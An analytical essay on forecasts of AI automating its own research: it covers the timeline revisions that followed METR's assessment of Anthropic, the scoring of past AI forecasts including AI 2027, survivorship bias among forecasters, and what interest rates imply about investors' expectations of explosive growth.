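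Current employees of frontier companies mostly thought that small improvements would be enough to get there. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven people named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many of both.

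This distinction has a large effect on dates. One researcher at a frontier company suggested calculating when AI would reach a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. Starting from September 2025, five doublings would end in June 2027 at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling, in November 2026 at 89 days, and in May 2028 at 196 days. But someone who thinks a shortage of good ideas is holding research back can't get a date from this calculation, because a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks may not bring better ideas.

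The split between companies and universities doesn't show which side is right. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand, while academics described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and these companies need to impress investors.

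Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on related subjects, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. Even in this group, technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, though only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

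### How forecasts end up decades apart

Definitions account for part of the gap. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car when given a robotic body. AI could take over AI research years before any system met the robotics requirement. The system also has to be public, so the question could stay open after a laboratory had built one internally. Comparing the median forecast on this question with Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher would therefore exaggerate how much the forecasters disagree.

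But forecasters can be decades apart even with the same definition. Suppose they all think that if AI research speeds itself up, some milestone will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, with every date in that period equally likely. Otherwise it will arrive at some point in the following fifty years, again with every date equally likely. They differ only in the chance they give the fast regime:

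| Chance of the fast regime | Median date |
|---|---|
| 55% | September 2029 |
| 45% | mid-2034 |
| 20% | late 2048 |
| 10% | early 2052 |

The first and third forecasters agree completely about how each regime would go, yet their medians are 19 years apart. Most of that gap comes from their views on bottlenecks, because someone who thinks computing power or good ideas will limit AI progress gives the fast regime less weight. The medians alone also understate how much they agree, since the forecaster with a median of 2048 still sees a one-in-five chance of the milestone before 2030.

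Lifland has a similar disagreement with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that transformative AI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* treats the step from better benchmark scores to wider effects as crucial to this disagreement. If Erdil is right that this step is slow, even very rapid progress on benchmarks might not make transformative AI arrive much sooner.

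### How long after full automation?

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues make two separate estimates that readers could easily combine into one forecast. The first is that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028 if METR's recent trend in time horizons continues. They also calculate that once AI does all the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

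The second figure comes from the same growth equation as the earlier worked cases. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and by then the pace is more than ten times its starting level.

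A λ of 1.40 is above the usual limit of 1 and means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier cases, it takes just over three years. The value of r may also be too high, because its 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three areas.

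Adding 17 months to mid-2028 would put a tenfold pace near the end of 2029. Chan and colleagues don't make this forecast, and it assumes that AI able to complete projects of several months could also do everything else in a laboratory. Their paper mentions obstacles that could prevent this or slow what follows, including tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that can take three months or more. They say there is no direct evidence on how much these runs would slow progress. They argue that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, which requires much less evidence than predicting a date.

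### Who changed their forecasts in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic moved some forecasts by years within a week. The AI Futures Project made the largest published revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

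Until then, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Now all the update's authors expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They tried several methods, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

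| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
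| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the full simulation, in which automation can speed up progress further. The group kept its existing model and selected the runs that matched the new evidence. In a typical selected run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the runs must also have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most of the selected runs.

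Selecting runs this way treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR considers AI's share of the speed-up substantially uncertain. Suppose someone trusted the old model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. If METR's report was ten times as likely to appear with a speed-up that large as without one, this person's probability should rise only to 29%. The report would have to be 24 times as likely for the probability to reach 50%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that the model was wrong and look for what to change. That is reasonable when a model gives such a low probability to what seems to have happened, but the selected runs come from that same model, which makes them a less reliable guide to 2027.

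Other forecasters changed their views less, or started with different expectations. In thezvi's account, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi made only a minor revision, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. One answer is that a company's claim about itself is weaker evidence than an outside assessment, even if the outsiders had to leave out much of what they saw.

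Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff and now on OpenAI's board, also warned of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

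The same article reports contrary evidence from OpenAI, which published a study with richer data than METR could release and found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. Many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so if such help were enough to double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI should probably have seen a larger increase. The result fits better with nostalgebraist's suggestion that part of Anthropic's speed-up was a gain OpenAI had made earlier, and it is a good reason to revise forecasts less than the AI Futures Project did.

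### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra gives the most dramatic date, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her argument starts with the roughly tenfold labour uplift she infers from METR's report, an uplift that better AI should raise further.

How much progress this would bring in a year depends heavily on how quickly the pace itself grows. If Anthropic's pace is twice the old one today:

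| What happens to the pace | Progress over the next year, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2 years |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 years |
| It doubles every three months | 11 years |

Even in the last row, superintelligence arrives within a year only if it is at most 11 years away at the old pace. Someone who thinks it is twenty years away at that pace could accept all of Cotra's reasoning about uplift and still expect it to take more than a year.

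Compounding is also harder because, as she cautions, uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find. The uplift reported by staff rose from 2 in February to 12 in October, doubling about every three months. If this continues for a year, uplift will grow sixteenfold. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and computing power, research input will grow by the square root of that, or fourfold.

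If β is 1, growing difficulty cancels this gain once software pulls ahead of its old path by a factor of four each year. Software that normally improves threefold a year would then improve twelvefold, or about 2.3 times as fast. If β is 0.5, software could pull ahead by a factor of sixteen each year and improve 3.5 times as fast. With software supplying half of all progress, the overall pace would settle at 1.6 times the old one if β is 1 and 2.3 times if β is 0.5. So even if uplift kept doubling every three months, the overall pace would end up close to METR's estimate of the current pace.

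The pace would keep rising only if uplift took less and less time to double. That could happen if AI took over the last tasks that hold researchers back, and Cotra may be right that it will. The staff reports don't show the doubling time getting shorter yet. Uplift took about two months to go from 2 to 4 in the spring, and roughly four months to go from 6 to 12 by October. These figures are informal answers about different models, so they are too rough to rule out a shorter doubling time. According to Mother Jones, Cotra thinks the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

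## How well have forecasts of rapid AI gains done?

Many of the people who now disagree about acceleration made earlier forecasts about AI, and a good number of those can now be checked. Most were about test scores or revenue, which are easier to predict, and very few were about whether AI would speed up its own development.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

A forecast can be scored if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true. This requires a date, a measure and a rule for settling doubtful cases. Judging whether the forecaster was too confident also requires a probability.

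*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's reply to AI 2027, forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. The forecast has a date but no measure of self-improvement. If AI had doubled the pace of research by then while people still directed the work, the sceptic and a critic could each claim to have been right.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a similar problem. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt defined the term precisely enough to test the prediction, then gave it a probability of about 6%. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Greenblatt would score 0.06², or about 0.004, if powerful AI doesn't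 arrive by early 2027, and 0.94², or about 0.88, if it does. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

Even a carefully written question can become impossible to score before its resolution date. In a 2025 survey, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped the category in April.

### Forecasts that were too slow

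In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of the 172 questions with what happened. Four were about AI test results: school competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU), comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) and the Olympiad gold that Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes:

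| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every row. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent, but better language models raised all the scores together, so the evidence is much closer to that of a single surprise.

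Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had seen the same error a year earlier. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores for June 2022, and the forecasts for MATH were far too low. But the forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

The errors continued after they were widely known. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from April and May 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026),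 Todd scored his own forecasts as a panellist alongside other people's.

| Question | Forecasters | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
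| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it looks. The panel's experts had expected AI to score 33% on this test of hard programming problems only at the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models combined. The organisers also keep changing the problems, and Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Both scores beat the forecast, but a forecasting question about a changing test should specify which version counts.

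The time horizon forecast shows more clearly what went wrong. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every 216 days. That is slower than METR's overall rate since 2019. At the rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the record would have reached about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

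Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how scores climb. On a test where AI is still weak, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high score than it seems.

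The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't finished checking it, which could take years, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Todd himself had put the chance of a Millennium-level solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

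Not every group was too slow. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them readers of its newsletter or followers on X. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
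| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters knew the field, and half of them expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they did not overestimate progress by much. Their largest benchmark error was an underestimate on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing a high score for hacking.

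### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known failures are older. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. More than sixty years later, they still can't. The chess forecast had a clear measure, so it could eventually come true, but the broader one depended on overcoming every obstacle to general machine ability, including many that nobody had found yet.

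Makers of self-driving cars repeated the error on a smaller scale. In late 2015 Elon Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford planned a large driverless taxi service for 2021, but it closed the company developing the technology in 2022. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast could be correct that such cars would exist by then and still be badly wrong about how common they would be. The cars had to handle rare situations almost perfectly before anyone could remove the driver, and early demonstrations gave little indication of how long that would take.

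AI company leaders made some of the most easily checked forecasts of rapid progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, counts the 90% forecast as missed.

The dispute is mainly about whose code Amodei meant. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's count for May, however, was "over 80%" of approved code. The share is unlikely to have fallen, so Cherny was probably describing a smaller group or counting differently. If Amodei meant all code everywhere, the more natural reading, his forecast was further off.

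The forecast therefore missed on any reading, though by much less than Simon's. Fourteen months after the statement, the forecaster's own company had come close to a level he had expected within six months. Todd suggests that what AI company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

The ledger's overall result sounds much harsher, with only one hit among five settled forecasts. The other three misses were forecasts that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme, and it scores each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true three months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. The ledger is therefore a poor way to find out how fast AI is progressing,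 though it is a good way to discourage loose talk.

Forecasters have overestimated some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So their low forecasts for AI came from their beliefs about AI rather than from general caution.

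### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains dozens of specific claims about the years before its intelligence explosion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compares its scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

The value of the leading company gives a simple illustration. The authors published in April 2025 and had this value reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached it in October, so two months of the scenario took six months in reality, a pace of about a third. Other predictions did much better:

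| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 or 1.04 |

The authors estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%. The authors calculate new dates by assuming that the rest of the scenario unfolds at the same reduced pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At a pace of 65%, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected somewhat later dates than this calculation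 gives, because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow.

The 65% depends on several choices, including how to average the predictions. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category because they think computing power is a weaker measure of AI's capabilities. That is reasonable, but they made the choice after the outcomes were known.

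The time horizon has two figures because the authors' original graph mistakenly showed a steeper path than their model produced. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, and 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matches the scenario's dates. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the lower figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while the higher one is a better measure of the model.

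The forecast scored worst, at 17%, on how much AI speeds up software research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. After the forecast came out, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was only about as high as its original estimate for the start of the year. The growth during the year may have been close to the prediction despite the low score.

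Many of the written predictions have a different weakness, which is that they were hard to get wrong. The authors judged most of them accurate, including that AI agents would be unreliable but that many companies would find uses for them, which would have been true in almost any plausible version of 2025. They concede that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published. They also rated their claim that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate, whereas AI Forecast Ledger marks a similar prediction about agents joining the workforce as a miss.

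A single pace also can't test the scenario's main claim, because progress in AI 2027 becomes extraordinary only in 2027, once AI does most of the research. Steady progress without a feedback loop could have matched the scenario's first year almost as well. The authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin the next year.

The scenario has no stated probability either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. More detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty come true is about 1%. The fair test is whether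 about sixteen do, which requires the authors to state in advance how confident they are in each claim.

### Benchmarks, the wider world and AI-driven acceleration

Whether forecasts were too slow or too fast depends heavily on the subject. On benchmark scores, most groups since 2021 have expected slower progress than occurred, though those closest to the field have often been about right. A 2016 survey did better than the recent ones. It asked AI researchers to date 32 specific achievements, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that, six years later, their answers as a whole were "just right".

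Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI traces part of this miss to an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct one, growth of two to three times a year would have given at most $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

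Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made the same pattern of errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, whereas the usual complaint is that AI does well on tests and disappoints in use. A year later, her benchmark forecasts were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, she reports that her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month after she made them.

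AI companies' revenue can grow long before AI changes the rest of the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Some consumer products also did poorly. Observer reports that web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users and that a trial with Walmart of shopping through ChatGPT had disappointing results.

The record on acceleration caused by AI is very short. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.15. His forecast for the year was hardly higher, at 1.15 to 1.3 according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, but later estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice the old pace.

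Greenblatt's forecast is probably too low, since METR's central estimate is well above it, but the measurement is too uncertain to settle the matter. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiplier of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that 0.3 increase, as METR guesses, its contribution alone would be 1.24, which is inside Greenblatt's range. Most forecasts of benchmark scores don't have this problem, because the companies or independent testers publish a number.

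AI 2027 did surprisingly well on this question after getting a bad grade in February. In its scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software supplies half of all progress, that raises the overall pace to 1.45 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying an overall pace of 1.7 times, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, their assessment went from far behind schedule to ahead of it, mostly because someone measured the speed-up from inside a company.

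The forecasts look less accurate when compared with AI's performance on real research. AI 2027 predicted that by July 2026, AI would complete coding tasks of about 11 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam compares this with the 15 minutes that OpenAI's models managed on internal research, and notes that Anthropic's chart of its own research shows no tasks that AI completed without people. He argues that nobody should call the scenario on track. But the prediction was about METR's tests and should be scored on them. Naam's own extrapolation on those tests reaches 11 hours with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so by that measure the scenario was only a couple of months early.

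### Should good benchmark forecasters be trusted on acceleration?

Benchmark results can favour one view of acceleration over another only if the two views predicted different results. Suppose two forecasters each gave a 70% chance to a benchmark result that then occurred, but one gives a 40% chance to an AI-driven doubling of progress next year and the other gives 5%. Their benchmark forecasts were equally accurate, so the result gives no reason to trust one over the other about the doubling.

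Epoch AI found that, in AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to outperform workers at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100.

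That tournament also gives a reason to be modest about anyone's skill at short-term forecasting, because individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also showed no sign of beating the rule. A forecaster can therefore build a very good record on benchmarks by extending trends, even though this method is certain to miss a change in the trend.

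The benchmark record carries some information about acceleration. If most people have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress over the next two years, a forecast based on their expectations will probably give too late a date for the automation of AI research. The record may be less informative about what happens after automation. Scores up to 2025 rose because companies trained larger models and improved their methods, with little help from AI, so predicting them required no opinion about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

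The AI Futures Project's record is the best test so far of whether forecasting skill carries over, and the result is mixed. Its April 2025 scenario came close to METR's later estimate of AI's contribution. Its more careful simulation from August 2026, which used over a year of additional data, had given a contribution that large a very low probability. Both comparisons depend on a single report about a single company.

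### Survivorship among celebrated forecasters

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and US limits on AI chip exports to China. In its introduction to AI 2027, Astral Codex Ten says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the export limits in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

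The first two exceptions predicted slower progress than occurred, like most AI forecasts of the time, while the third overestimated an effect on society. The record is impressive for such a specific document, though the account comes from one of his co-authors on AI 2027. Its value also depends on what other well-informed people expected in 2021. If a small group of researchers already thought that larger language models would soon be useful and expensive, they deserve some of the credit.

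People also remember the scenario because it turned out well. Suppose 500 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. On average, about five of them will get at least nine right. Readers who hear only about those five will mistake luck for foresight. Now suppose that 2% of forecasters have real insight and get each question right 90% of the time, while everyone else guesses. Getting at least nine answers right then raises the chance that a forecaster has real insight from 2% to 58%, which leaves a 42% chance that they were guessing.

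Surveys such as LEAP avoid this problem by recording everyone's answers before the outcomes are known. But people choose whether to take part, which biases the samples, and the wording of a question can change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews experts' habit of placing human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 in a few years, and the review leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were following the same habit. Surveying the same people repeatedly should help distinguish the two.

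An individual forecaster's next forecast is better evidence of skill than the one that made them famous, because nobody picked it after seeing the result. In the coin-tossing example, a second run of at least nine correct answers would raise the chance of real insight from 58% to about 99%. AI 2027 was a second test of this kind for Kokotajlo, who was already well known when it appeared. Progress has run at 65% to 75% of the pace it predicted, which makes it more accurate than most forecasts published for the same period, so he probably has real skill at predicting what AI will be able to do. He has no record yet on the takeoff that made the scenario famous, because it is set in 2027.

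## What would interest rates show if investors expected explosive growth?

Investors rarely publish probabilities, but their expectations affect the interest rates they accept. People who lend money for thirty years should demand a higher rate if they expect AI to make everyone far richer, or to kill everyone, before the loan ends. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this idea to infer what bond investors believe about AI. It favors bonds over shares because faster growth raises both a company's future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, which move share prices in opposite directions.

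### Why expecting to be rich raises interest rates

An extra $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Someone who expects to be much richer next year therefore wants to spend some of that money now, by borrowing or by saving less. If everyone expects to be richer, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so the interest rate rises until lending matches borrowing.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, an assumption economists call log utility. If a person spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year, a dollar next year will be worth only 100/130 as much to them as a dollar now, so they will lend a dollar only if they are repaid at least $1.30. If they also value spending now 1% more than spending a year later, they will need about $1.31, an interest rate of about 31%.

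The general rule is:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The discount rate ρ covers impatience and the chance of not being alive to spend the money. θ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. Log utility means θ is 1. If θ is 2, someone whose spending doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before.

With log utility, a discount rate of 1% and the usual growth of about 2% a year, the rule gives a real interest rate of 3%. If people were certain of 30% annual growth, a common threshold for explosive growth, the rate would be 31%.

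The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. In an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct within a year and otherwise expects their income to stay the same. At an interest rate of zero, a $10 loan costs this person only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. The person would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%. Real rates could therefore be high because investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

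Real rates in 2022 suggested that investors expected neither. The 30-year real rate in the US ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. The essay concludes that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors are making a very expensive mistake.

### Does the rule hold in practice?

Chow and colleagues tested the rule mainly with inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yield, the yearly return if the bond is held to the end, is already a real rate. For countries without such bonds, they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They took growth forecasts from surveys covering 89 countries.

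When forecasters raised their expected growth for the next ten years by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose in every comparison, by between 0.2 and 1 point and by 0.53 on average. If θ is 0.53 rather than 1, going from 2% growth to 30% raises the real rate by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be far outside the range of the data.

But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The main results also exclude outliers, defined as cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys. Chow and colleagues say the direction stays the same when they include these cases, but the evidence is still about small changes in ordinary growth. They also say that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but their main test of causation, which uses patent announcements, was unfinished in the 2023 version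 of the paper.

For expected growth to raise interest rates, an extra dollar must also become less valuable to people as they get richer. If AI leads to new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, extra money could stay valuable however much they already have. It could also stay valuable if people care mostly about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone equally wouldn't change their relative position.

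Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. If growth varies around its average along a bell curve, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ² × variance of g

If θ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth rises from 2% to 10%, the last term lowers the real rate by 2 percentage points rather than 0.08. Expected annual growth would have to rise by almost 1 point to keep the rate unchanged. AI could therefore lead investors to expect faster growth and still lower real rates.

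### A one-in-five chance of a boom

Almost nobody is certain that explosive growth is coming, so the calculation below estimates how a moderate probability of it would affect yields. It uses the same theory as Chow and colleagues but is not theirs.

Suppose investors have log utility and a discount rate of 1% a year, and growth is usually 2% a year. They see a 20% chance that annual growth will jump to 30% after ten years and stay there. They are pricing a bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment of $1 after 30 years. In each scenario, the payment's value today is current consumption divided by consumption in year 30, discounted by a further 1% a year.

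In the ordinary world, consumption grows by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the payment is worth 0.549 before discounting. In the boom, it grows by a factor of e^6.2, or about 490, so the payment is worth only 0.002:

price = e^(−0.3) × (0.8 × 0.549 + 0.2 × 0.002) = 0.326

yield = −ln(0.326) / 30 = 3.7%

Without any chance of a boom, the yield would be 3%. A one-in-five chance of a boom raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Investors would be so rich in a boom that they hardly value the bond's payment in that case. It accounts for less than a thousandth of the bond's price, and the rest comes from the value of being paid if there is no boom.

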